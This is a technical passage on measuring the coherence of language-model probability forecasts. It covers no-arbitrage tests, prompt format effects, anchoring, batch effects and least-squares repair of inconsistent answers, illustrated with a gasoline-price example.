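Checking the rules one at a time leaves two problems. Some violations only appear when many answers are combined, and a gap in one rule is hard to compare with a gap in another. De Finetti's betting argument solves both. Treat each stated probability as a price, so that a contract paying $1 if gasoline is above $4.00 costs 46 cents. A bettor can buy or sell any fraction of a contract at that price. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, puts the theorem, two conditions are equivalent:

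1. No combination of bets at the stated probabilities gives the bettor a profit in every possible case.
2. Some probability distribution over all the possible cases contains every one of the stated probabilities.

Because the equivalence holds in both directions, a set of answers that passes the betting test also satisfies all six rules and any other rule that follows from the laws of probability. Further consistency tests on the same answers are therefore unnecessary.

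To find the best combination of bets, list the cases that the questions distinguish. Here there are three: a price of at most $4.00, one between $4.00 and $4.20, and one above $4.20. Let p_i be the stated probability of event i, and let M_ij be 1 if the event happens in case j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake b_i on each event, positive for buying and negative for selling, and earns b_i(M_ij − p_i) from it in case j. The arbitrage profit is

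max over b of min over j of Σ_i b_i(M_ij − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The inner minimum is the bettor's worst-case profit, and the limit on the total stake stops the bettor from doubling that profit by doubling every bet. Finding the best bets is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the gasoline example, the bettor does best by selling a third of a contract on a price above $4.00 and buying a third of a contract on each of the two bins.

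| Bet | Now | At most $4.00 | $4.00 to $4.20 | Above $4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell ⅓ on "above $4.00" at 46% | +15.3¢ | 0 | −33.3¢ | −33.3¢ |
| Buy ⅓ on "$4.00 to $4.20" at 25% | −8.3¢ | 0 | +33.3¢ | 0 |
| Buy ⅓ on "above $4.20" at 15% | −5.0¢ | 0 | 0 | +33.3¢ |
| Total | +2.0¢ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bettor collects 2 cents at the start, and the later payments cancel out whatever the price of gasoline, so the arbitrage profit is 0.02 per unit staked.

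The same number is also the smallest d for which moving each stated probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent. In the example, it is enough to move each number by 2 percentage points, changing 46%, 25% and 15% to 44%, 27% and 17%. No smaller d works, because the three changes together have to close a gap of 6 points.

Suppose a coherent set of probabilities q lies within d of the stated probabilities p. If q were the true distribution, the bettor's expected profit would be Σ b_i(q_i − p_i), which is at most d because the stakes b_i add up to at most 1. A sure profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it is also at most d. By the minimax theorem, the largest sure profit equals the expected profit the bettor would make if an opponent chose q first and the bettor then chose the stakes. The bettor would put the whole stake on the event with the largest difference between q_i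 and p_i, so the opponent would choose the coherent q that makes this difference as small as possible. The largest sure profit therefore equals that smallest possible difference. Andrews and Sarkar prove the result this way, as does Dragonevskiy (2026) in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, which traces it to work by Schervish and others from 2002 onwards.

The calculation can also include quantiles. A median of $4.10 means that the model assigns a 50% probability to a price of at most $4.10. If its bins put 60% at or below $4.00, the bettor sells half a contract on the $4.00 threshold at 60%, buys half a contract on the $4.10 threshold at 50%, and makes at least 5 cents.

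The linear program is small for a single price, because ten thresholds divide the possible prices into only eleven cases. It grows quickly when the questions concern several outcomes. For example, four bins on each of four days give 4⁴ = 256 cases. Dragonevskiy points out that checking full coherence is NP-complete for arbitrary logical statements, so no known method is fast for every large set of them.

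Random variation between sessions also produces a profit. If each of the three gasoline answers varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the gap between the range and its two bins has a standard deviation of 3√3, or 5.2 points. A gap of 6 points or more would occur about a quarter of the time even if the model's average answers were perfectly consistent. Because the profit can't be negative, random errors don't cancel out when the researcher averages the profit over many outcomes. Asking each question in 20 sessions and averaging the answers before computing the gap reduces its standard deviation to 1.2 points, so a gap of 6 points would be strong evidence of a real inconsistency.

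### Early tests on yes-or-no questions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied several of these rules to forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table gives the share of cases with a violation of more than 0.2 on the study's scale.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Two wordings of one event | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Ordered thresholds or dates | 42.0% | 16.0% |
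| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The stronger model did much better on the simple rules, but hardly better on Bayes' rule, which connects conditional probabilities.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked at the direction of the errors. They asked two GPT and two Llama models about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England, and combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero. One was P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). As with people's judgments, the average was above zero when the expression added more probabilities than it subtracted, and close to zero when it added and subtracted the same number.

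A pull towards 50% would explain it. If the real probability is p, the stated one is (1 − λ)p + λ/2, which is the partition dependence formula with two bins, yes and no. With λ = 0.1, five gasoline bins asked about in separate sessions would total 115%, and ten would total 140%. This pull can't be the cause of the inconsistency in the example, where the range has a higher probability than its two bins combined. It would turn probabilities of 25% and 15% for the bins and 40% for the range into 27.5%, 18.5% and 41%, so the bins would total 46%, more than the range. The sign of each gap is therefore worth recording as well as its size.

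*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten rules and measured violations of all of them by the profit a bettor could make from the inconsistency. It counted a violation when this profit was at least as large as for a model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The reasoning model o1-mini committed a violation on more than half of the pairs made up of an event and its opposite. It did better on pairs in which one event implies the other, with violations on 27% of pairs in one set of questions and 18% in another.

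Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Forecasters that were more consistent overall tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. Consistency on complements predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations from −0.36 to 0.67. Consistency with the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B) predicted it best, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92. They note that better models may be better at both consistency and accuracy. To apply the multiplication rule to gasoline prices, one would ask a model for the chance that oil exceeds $100 a barrel, the chance that gasoline exceeds $4.00 if oil exceeds $100, and the chance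 of both.

Researchers can apply the same idea to probabilities read from a model's activations instead of its written answers. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes to estimate how far a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then checked whether the estimates for two statements, and for the second given the first, could come from one joint distribution. Across 12 models, the estimates rarely fit one exactly, but the adjustment needed was typically small, with a median root-mean-square size from 0.015 in the best subject area to 0.062 in the worst. These figures measure changes to estimates for statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, so they aren't comparable with arbitrage profits on prices.

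### Fourteen questions about the next day's return

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar tested a whole distribution over a number, which none of those studies did. They used stock returns, drawing 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 "stock-days". The prompt contained the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The questions were about the next day's return on the same scale.

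Three edges, at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, divide the possible returns into four bins. An event can include or leave out each bin, so there are 2⁴ = 16 events. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one leaves 14, including the four bins, their complements, and ranges such as "between −1 and 1". A single linear program includes all the consistency rules for the 14 questions about these events. The models had to give their answers to four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

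One set of answers had the same fault as the gasoline example. The model assigned a probability of 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the third. Dividing that gap among three bets gives a profit of 0.011.

The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that Andrews and Sarkar had chosen for their detailed experiments because it had looked unusually coherent in earlier trials. Its average profit was 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199. To fit a single distribution, GPT-OSS-120B's answers typically had to move by at most a fifth of a percentage point, while at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities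 had to move by about 20 points. A forecast with errors that large can't support a decision about a price cap, because the decision would depend on which of the model's numbers the firm happened to use.

Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Next-day returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster couldn't have done much better than a mediocre one. The rankings by profit and Brier score still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The data separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models by profit but only 32 by Brier score. Coherence is thus an easy way to tell models apart when outcomes are few or noisy, as with a gasoline price published once a month. Some of the models may have seen the returns in training, which would make their Brier scores misleadingly good but wouldn't explain their incoherence.

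The answers were less consistent when some questions linked several outcomes. For each date, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the 14 questions about each of the two stocks, plus 16 questions about both, such as whether the first stock would fall in the lowest bin and the second in the highest. Adding the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Questions linking two, three or four days also raised it.

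Part of such an increase is automatic, because a bettor with more events to choose from can never do worse. A second experiment therefore used eight events in every set, the four bins of one stock and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events split one bin according to what the other stock did, so their probabilities had to add up to that bin's. In the other sets, each joint event belonged to a different bin, so their probabilities did not have to add up to any bin's. Profits were 0.0010 higher for the linked sets with two stocks and 0.0021 higher with two days, so the models did have trouble with the relationships between events.

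Suppose a firm buys fuel every month. The value of a cap on its average price from April to June depends on whether a high April price makes a high May price more likely. Three separate monthly forecasts don't contain that information, even if each is good. The firm should ask the model directly about combinations of months, and expect those answers to be less consistent with each other than the monthly ones.

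Andrews and Sarkar also asked about one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, for which Brier scores can't be calculated until years from now. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, several times the average for next-day returns. All of these results come from stock returns, and the linked experiments used only one model. That model's profit also changed a great deal with the wording of the prompt, and fell almost to zero when one prompt contained all 14 questions.

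### Comparing incoherence with error

With real forecasts, nobody knows which probability the evidence supported. A model's 40% forecast may have been right even if the event happened. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by using 1,000 small artificial worlds where the right probability can be calculated. Each world has four groups of objects. The prompt gives the number of objects in each group and, usually, the probability that an object in the group would produce some observed evidence.

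In one world, four groups have 67, 85, 9 and 79 objects, and the evidence has a probability of 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2 in those groups, respectively. Multiplying each group's size by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, so the chance that the object comes from one of the first two groups is 110/158.5, or 69.4%. Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities for a list of options, gave 84% when asked for the probability of the event and 97% when asked to choose between two options.

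The two answers differ by 13 points, which proves that at least one is wrong. But the errors are 14.6 and 27.6 points, 21.1 on average, and the disagreement accounts for less than a third of that. For any two answers p and p′ about an event whose right probability is q, Chen and Li use the identity

(|p − q| + |p′ − q|)/2 = |p − p′|/2 + (distance from q to the interval between p and p′).

The first term on the right, here 6.5 points, can be computed without knowing q. The second, here 14.6 points, is the error that both answers share, which no consistency test can detect. Across the four systems in the study, disagreement between the two kinds of request accounted for 11% to 52% of the average error.

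In the gasoline example, the model gives a 46% probability of a price above $4.00 when asked directly, while its bins imply 40%. By the identity, these two figures must be wrong by at least 3 points on average. If the evidence supports 20%, they are wrong by 23 points on average, and comparing them detects only 3 of those points.

The other systems were Kev, an open model designed for the same kind of task as Jev, and two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, from before and after it was trained as an assistant. The table ranks them by the error of their distribution over all the categories in a world and gives the average size of three inconsistencies.

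| System | Rank by error (1 = smallest) | Complements | Categories against the event they make up | Two requests for one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 1 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Jev | 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained as an assistant | 3 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, base | 4 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Kev had the most accurate distributions, but the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by 51 points on average. These results came from different kinds of request. Kev's answers were comparatively good when it received the full list of categories and its probabilities had to total 100%. When asked a yes-or-no question, it gave too much probability to yes, whether the question was about the event or its opposite. Its average error on questions about a single event was 29 points, compared with 19 for Jev.

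A large inconsistency shows that at least one way of asking gives bad answers, but not which one. A firm that found Kev's complements adding up to 150% would do better to switch from yes-or-no questions to the bin form than to discard the model. The readout can also cause part of the inconsistency. When Chen and Li swapped the order of "yes" and "no" along with the labels that stood for them, the complement gap for the assistant version of Qwen fell from 0.80 to 0.44.

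The study seems to contradict the strong link between coherence and accuracy in the stock data, but it tested only four small systems, which is little evidence of how larger ones would rank. Its tasks are also not forecasts, since each prompt contains everything needed for the exact answer. The size of the shared error is a more useful result, and no study of real prices could have measured it.

### Coherent answers that are still bad

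A distribution can satisfy all six rules and still be far too narrow, as when a forecaster is certain that gasoline will cost between $3.80 and $4.00. Tests on a number are harder to pass with one fixed answer than tests on yes-or-no questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that always answering 50% passes some tests, since it satisfies the rule for complements and gives reworded questions the same answer. It fails on bins, because five bins at 50% each total 250%.

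Dragonevskiy found that Qwen2.5-7B looked almost perfectly coherent on groups of related statements about topics such as capital cities, people's ages and the heights of mountains, with a median arbitrage profit of 0.0001. But most of its answers were close to 0% or 100%, including many about invented people and objects, about which it had no information. When it was asked about the same fact in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question, the differences between its answers allowed an average arbitrage profit of 0.064.

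The overall median also hid large differences between topics. On statements and their negations or rewordings, the model's median profit was zero for capital cities but between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5, for mountain heights and river lengths. A coherence test should therefore use outcomes the model is unsure about and report the results by topic. For distributions, it should also report the average spread alongside the profit, so that readers can tell whether a low profit comes from careful or overconfident answers.

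The profit also depends on which questions are asked. The gasoline answers had a gap of 6 points between the range and its two bins, which earned the bettor 0.02 using three bets. Suppose another session gives 60% to a price of at most $4.00. That figure and the 46% total 106%, which is also a gap of 6 points, but the bettor needs only two bets to exploit it and makes 0.03. If the model had instead given 10%, 20% and 30% to the three lower bins, the bettor would need four bets, including one on the 46% answer, and would make 0.015. Profits are comparable between two models only if both answered the same questions. The prompts should also give the model the same role throughout, as Andrews recommends, because an optimistic trader and a cautious forecaster can reasonably disagree.

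Finally, the measure treats a percentage point the same everywhere, although a point matters much more in the tail. Answers of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite give a profit of 0.05, and so do answers of 89% and 1%. The second error is worse for anyone who relies on the 1%, since the other answer implies 11%. The betting rule of Paleka and colleagues uses logarithms of the probabilities and gives profits of about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The delivery firm's $5.00 cap depends on probabilities below 1%, where a threefold disagreement between two sessions would hardly show in the ordinary profit. The firm should therefore compare the two tail probabilities as a ratio.

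A reasonable test for the original five bins has 11 questions: the chance that the price is above each of the four edges, the chance that it is at or below each edge, and the chance that it falls in each of the three middle bins. The first eight questions already cover the two end bins. Asking each question in 20 sessions in dollars per gallon and another 20 in dollars per litre takes 440 sessions. The linear program then treats the two versions of each question as two prices for the same contract.

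## How wording, grouping and irrelevant details change the answers

A gasoline forecast should be the same whether the prompt lists the highest price first or last, and whether or not it mentions that the user had coffee that morning. If a detail of the prompt changes the answers without adding information about the outcome, the change is a format effect. Coherence tests miss some of these effects. Suppose an optimistic remark in the prompt raises every quantile of the gasoline forecast by 18 cents. The answers still fit a single distribution, so the arbitrage profit stays at zero, but the forecast probability of a price above $4.25 rises from 12% to about 30%.

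### Comparing a new prompt with repeats of the old one

To measure a format effect, a researcher keeps the outcome and the evidence fixed, changes one feature of the prompt, and runs each version in n separate sessions. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of σ across sessions, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With σ = 3 percentage points and 20 sessions per version, that is just under 1 point. A 1-point difference in the stated chance of a price above $4.00 could therefore easily be noise, while a 4-point difference is strong evidence of a format effect.

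A change of format can also raise some forecasts and lower others, so that the changes cancel out in the average over many outcomes. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this, but chance alone makes that average positive, at about 0.8 points in the example, even if the format makes no difference. Running the same prompt in two groups of sessions measures this baseline directly.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares how much models' stated probabilities vary when a prompt is repeated and when it is reworded, using four datasets. Across repeats of the standard prompt, the standard deviation averaged 0.097. Telling the models that their answers would be scored with a squared-error rule changed the probabilities by 0.123 (root mean square). Most of the excess over 0.097 came from Llama, whose probabilities changed by 0.218. For DeepSeek and two settings of GPT, the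 changes were between 0.07 and 0.11, about the same as the variation between repeats.

Almost any edit can change a few answers, so it helps to have a second baseline with a trivial edit, such as labelling the questions with letters instead of numbers. A format effect no larger than the effect of the trivial edit gives little evidence about the feature the researcher meant to test.

### Fourteen versions of one set of questions

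Andrews and Sarkar tested 14 changes to their prompt about next-day stock returns, using GPT-OSS-120B and the same 14 events each time. The original prompt, which asked one question per session, produced a profit of 0.0021. Random variation explains little of this profit, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repeats.

| Change to the original prompt | Effect on the arbitrage profit |
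|---|---|
| Add how many of the past 60 returns fell in each bin | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the returns in each bin, start from those shares and then use its judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
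| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant note (seven versions) | Higher for six of the seven, in some cases about ten times as high |

The first two changes direct the model to the same frequencies but have opposite effects. Every session starts from the same numbers when the prompt supplies the frequencies, but has to count the 60 returns again when the prompt prescribes the procedure. Miscounting one return changes a share by 1.7 percentage points. If that happens in only one of three questions whose answers should add up, the bettor gains 0.0056, more than twice the original profit. The instruction to use judgment can make sessions differ further. For gasoline, putting a finished summary of past prices in the prompt is therefore safer than describing how to make one.

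The headline may well have contained useful information, so a higher profit doesn't mean that the forecasts were less accurate. But the forecasts in each session depended on a fresh estimate of how much the news mattered. Showing the returns of a second stock also raised the profit on questions about the first stock alone. Next-day forecasts were more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two, for no obvious reason.

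The irrelevant notes came from "the person requesting this forecast". The profit rose most after a note that the person felt optimistic and one that read "my gut says the probability is around 70%". It also rose when the person mentioned a phone battery at 70%, a morning coffee, fear about the stock, or having invested 10% of their savings in it. Only a note about enjoying gambling had no significant effect.

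A small pull towards 70% would be enough to explain a tenfold increase in profit. Suppose the model states (1 − λ)p + 0.7λ instead of its real probability p, with λ = 0.045. If four bins each have a probability of 25%, the model states 27% for each, which would not look odd to a user, but the total is 108%. A bettor who sells a quarter of a contract on each bin makes 0.02, about ten times the original profit.

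Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, however, since the coffee note contained no number. To isolate the effect of the number, a researcher should compare two notes that differ only in the number, such as a battery at 20% and one at 70%. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses such pairs for questions about quantities. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator and another to a reliable source. The anchoring index is

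[ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimate changes in proportion to the anchor. For a future gasoline price, the researcher could centre the anchors on the latest price. If that price is $4.00, the anchors are $6.00 and $2.67, and medians of $4.05 and $3.80 respectively would give an index of 0.08. The index should be 0 when the anchor is a random number, but a model can reasonably take some account of an anchor from a reliable source.

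The wording of real evidence matters too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), also by Jhang, asked 15 model configurations for the probability of a statement about an everyday scene before and after they read one new sentence. When the prompt presented the sentence as something "you learned", the probability moved 16 to 29 points in the right direction on average. Introducing it with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the configurations. Some reduction is reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence. But in several configurations this wording also moved more answers in the wrong direction, which a weaker source doesn't justify. A gasoline prompt should use the same wording for every news item unless the sources really differ in reliability.

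### Why asking everything at once produces coherent answers

Within one session, a model can calculate later answers from earlier ones. If it has given a 46% chance of a price above $4.00 and a 25% chance of a price between $4.00 and $4.20, it can subtract to get a 21% chance of a price above $4.20. In a separate session, it has to estimate that chance from the evidence and might give 15%.

The other results for grouped questions fit this explanation. Pairing an event with its complement, which makes the required total obvious, lowered the profit. Pairing less directly related events raised it. The number of questions in a session therefore seems to matter less than how obvious the relationship between their answers is. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one prompt, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce, even though the events were in random order.

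Coherent answers within one session don't show that the model has a single underlying distribution. Suppose one session starts with the lowest threshold and produces the 46%, 25% and 21% given earlier. Another starts at the top and gives 15% for a price above $4.20, 25% for the range below that, and their sum, 40%, for a price above $4.00. Each set is coherent, but a bettor could buy half a contract on a price above $4.20 at the second session's 15%, sell it at the first session's 21%, and make a sure profit of 0.03. Evidence for a single distribution would have to come from agreement between separate sessions, or between lists in different orders.

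The coherence test by Filbry and colleagues, which found violations to be much rarer within one chat than across separate chats, has the same limitation. The ten scenarios that tested the order of thresholds all concerned numerical results, such as a house price index, baseball attendance or the price of Bitcoin, so the answers to each set of six thresholds are six points on a distribution. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's stock would close below $150 on some day in 2026, but a 90% chance that it would close below $140. Gemma-4-31B made the same mistake, giving 70% and 80%. Qwen-2.5-32B gave 30% for $140 and 60% for $130.

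In the single chat, Filbry and colleagues kept the earlier questions and answers in view and always asked about the thresholds in order from least to most extreme. A model could therefore pass by never giving a higher number than its previous one. Filbry and colleagues suggest that violations arise because separate chats lack a common representation of the event, not because models cannot apply the rules. The results support the second claim better than the first. Some violations will also come from random variation, because they used a temperature of 0.7. If neighbouring thresholds should differ by 2 points and each answer has a standard deviation of 3 points, a neighbouring pair is in the wrong order about a third of the time, and most series of six contain at least one violation.

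Some of the reworded questions were not quite equivalent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" could both be right. Large gaps are harder to explain this way. For example, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, for a total of 123%.

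### Answers that depend on the rest of the batch

Because a model uses its earlier answers, putting unrelated questions in one prompt can also make its answers worse. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured this by asking models for 25 independent verdicts at a time. The models judged whether social media comments were harmful, graded students' short answers, and rated reviews from one to five stars. For each task, Xie and Alanwar randomly divided the same 2,000 items into batches several times.

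For five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, regrouping the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on comments and students' answers. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%, and numerical noise in the computation changed at most 2.1%. When the model graded one student's answer alone, it chose "correct" with a probability of 97%. In three random batches, it chose "partial" (100%), "partial" (85%) and "correct" (100%), so the high token probabilities did not indicate that the grade was unstable. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, regrouping changed 6% to 15% of decisions. On the easier star ratings, it changed only 3% to 4% of the small models' decisions.

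The order of the other items accounted for most of the effect, followed by the item's own position in the list and then by which items were in the batch. Reordering the other items changed 4% of decisions at the first position, compared with 10% to 12% at the other positions tested, presumably because the model had not yet written any other verdicts. Xie and Alanwar also edited batches partway through an answer. Replacing the earlier verdicts but keeping the texts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts but keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%, so the model's own earlier answers are only part of the cause.

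Overall accuracy hardly changed. Measured against human labels, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one changed by between −0.033 and +0.010. Many individual answers can change without affecting the average, which may help explain why Renda and colleagues found that prompts and protocols mattered little for accuracy and calibration.

A small effect on scores can also change many decisions. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, a batch effect that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores changes 4.5% of decisions if the threshold is at the median, and one that accounts for 10% changes 14.4%. A one-cent change in the expected payout per gallon can change the delivery firm's decision if that payout is close to the cap's 3-cent price.

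It is reasonable to ask about several thresholds for the same gasoline price together, because the answers should depend on each other. Unrelated forecasts, such as those of gasoline, rainfall and unemployment, belong in separate sessions.

### Uncertainty when there is little evidence

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, looked at the spread of a model's answers, whereas the experiments so far looked at how prompts changed single probabilities or verdicts. They showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other positions, either one position per session or all positions in one answer. To compare these methods, they repeated each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The models, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, answered without writing out any reasoning.

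One version of the prompt warned that many curves could fit the observations. Another, used as a control, contained an irrelevant warning about describing food. When the model gave the height at only one position per session, the relevant warning widened the spread of answers where the observations left the most room for different curves, while the control had little effect. When the model gave all the heights in one answer, the relevant warning had a much smaller effect.

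To test whether the model's answers varied more where the observed points left more uncertainty, Lei and Cooper generated many curves that passed through those points and calculated the variance of the curves' heights at each position. They computed the rank correlation between this variance and the variance of the model's answers. For example, if a prompt gives gasoline prices only for January and March, the February price should be more certain than the September price, so a model whose answers varied more for February would have a negative correlation. With neutral prompts, the correlations were often weak or negative. The warning improved them when each position had its own session, but much less when the model gave all the heights together.

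A rank correlation measures only whether the spreads are in the right order, so it would be the same if every spread were ten times too narrow. The result shows that a sentence about missing evidence can improve the order of the spreads, but not that it gives them the right width.

The wording of a prompt can also act as evidence. Naming the correct type of curve improved the predictions, and naming a wrong type made them worse. Describing gasoline prices in passing as "steadily rising" may have a similar effect. The order of the observations mattered too. As Lei and Cooper added points one at a time, the models' confidence fell before it recovered, and the same points in a different order could lead to different final predictions. Order does not affect the final result of a statistical model that uses the same observations.

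Predictions given together formed more coherent curves than separate ones, but they fitted the observations and the stated type of curve less well. Separate sessions also lose the relationship between outcomes, which can make a forecast of an average much too narrow. Suppose April, May and June prices each have a standard deviation of 27.5 cents and a correlation of 0.8 with one another. Their average then has a standard deviation of about 26 cents. If each month's price is drawn in a separate session, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 16 cents because the draws are independent.

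### Number formats, multiple estimates and reasoning

Asking a model for a number on a fine scale doesn't guarantee that it will make fine distinctions. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models how confident they were in their answers to test questions. Models tend to repeat two or three values on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

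Confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20. Dai and Wang measured this with a ratio that equals 1 when the ratings use all the information available in the answers. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4-Maverick. The ratings stayed near the top of the scale when Dai and Wang raised its bottom from 0 to 60.

In Jhang's experiments on probability problems with exact answers, smaller scales made models less likely to repeat a percentage from the prompt but increased their errors. A 0 to 20 scale also limits forecasts to steps of 5%, which are too coarse to be useful for the chance of gasoline above $5.00. A reasonable compromise is to ask for percentages with decimals and check how often the model uses them.

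Asking for several estimates at once also has mixed effects. When the models in *Hearsay or Fact?* gave five estimates with weights instead of one probability, the share of extreme results (at most 5% or at least 95%) fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. But in most configurations the answers also responded less to new evidence, by up to 14 points. In Jhang's other study, asking for estimates with weights rather than estimates alone raised the average error on two kinds of problem by 2.8 and 2.1 points. Using or ignoring the weights when averaging the same five estimates changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves.

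Reasoning before answering helps most when the prompt contains everything needed for a calculation. In one of Filbry and colleagues' tasks, the right probabilities for two invented proteins were 97% and 3%. Gemma-4-31B gave 64% and 36% without reasoning, and exactly the right figures with it. But in a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code and made up the results, giving 85% to a protein whose probability was 26%. With access to Python, it gave 27%. An evaluator should record whether the model could reason and use tools, since either can change the answer more than any rewording.

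### A minimum set of variations

The standard prompt could ask for the chance that the gasoline price will exceed each of six thresholds: $3.60, $3.80, $4.00, $4.20, $4.25 and $5.00. All six should be in one session, in ascending order and with reasoning. The evaluator then compares the answers with those from these versions.

| Version | What changes | Sessions per outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | Nothing | 20 |
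| Trivial edit | Letters instead of numbers as labels | 20 |
| Separate questions | One threshold per session | 120 |
| Reversed order | The highest threshold comes first | 20 |
| Other units | Dollars per litre, with thresholds to four decimal places | 20 |
| Irrelevant number | A phone battery at 20% or at 70% | 40 |
| No reasoning | The model answers immediately | 20 |

Including 20 sessions for the standard prompt, this makes 280 sessions per outcome, or 8,400 for 30 outcomes. If the forecast uses quantiles, another version should ask for the median last instead of first, because published studies don't seem to have tested how that order affects the spread of a model's forecast.

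For each version, the evaluator should report the average change and the average absolute change in the chance of a price above $4.00, next to the same figures for the identical repeat and the trivial edit. The evaluator should also report the change in the interquartile range, the ratio of the two chances of a price above $5.00, and the arbitrage profit both within and between sessions. For the battery notes, the important comparison is between 20% and 70%.

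It is best to decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Jhang did this for 45 tests of judgment biases and answer formats. Eleven confirmed an effect in a particular direction, but only one effect clearly exceeded the preset minimum. The delivery firm could set its minimum as a number of outcomes, out of 30, for which it would buy a cap under one version of the prompt but not another.

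## Repairing inconsistent answers and combining several

The model's five bins for the April gasoline price (10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%) imply a 40% chance of a price above $4.00, but when asked for that chance separately, it gave 46%. The delivery firm needs a single distribution to work out what a price cap is worth, so it has to change at least one answer. A repair replaces the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent set. Software can do this without another call to the model, but the result depends on how one measures distance and on how much weight each answer gets.

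### The nearest coherent set

Least squares picks the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared changes. Suppose the repair adds a percentage points to each of the two bins above $4.00. The three lower bins then have to lose 2a points in total, and taking 2a/3 from each keeps the squares smallest. The separate answer has to move from 46% to 40 + 2a. The sum of squared changes is

2a² + 3(2a/3)² + (6 − 2a)²,

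which is smallest at a = 18/11, or about 1.6 points.

| | Below $3.60 | $3.60 to $3.80 | $3.80 to $4.00 | $4.00 to $4.20 | Above $4.20 | Above $4.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 46% |
| Repaired | 8.9% | 18.9% | 28.9% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 43.3% |

This treats all six answers as equally reliable. If the 46% were the average of four sessions and the bins came from one, the 46% would have a quarter of the random error variance and should get four times the weight. The repaired chance of a price above $4.00 would then be 45.0%. If each bin instead got four times the weight of the 46%, the repaired chance would be 41.4%. The arbitrage profit also measures the distance to the same coherent sets of answers, but it uses the largest change to any single answer instead of the sum of squared changes.

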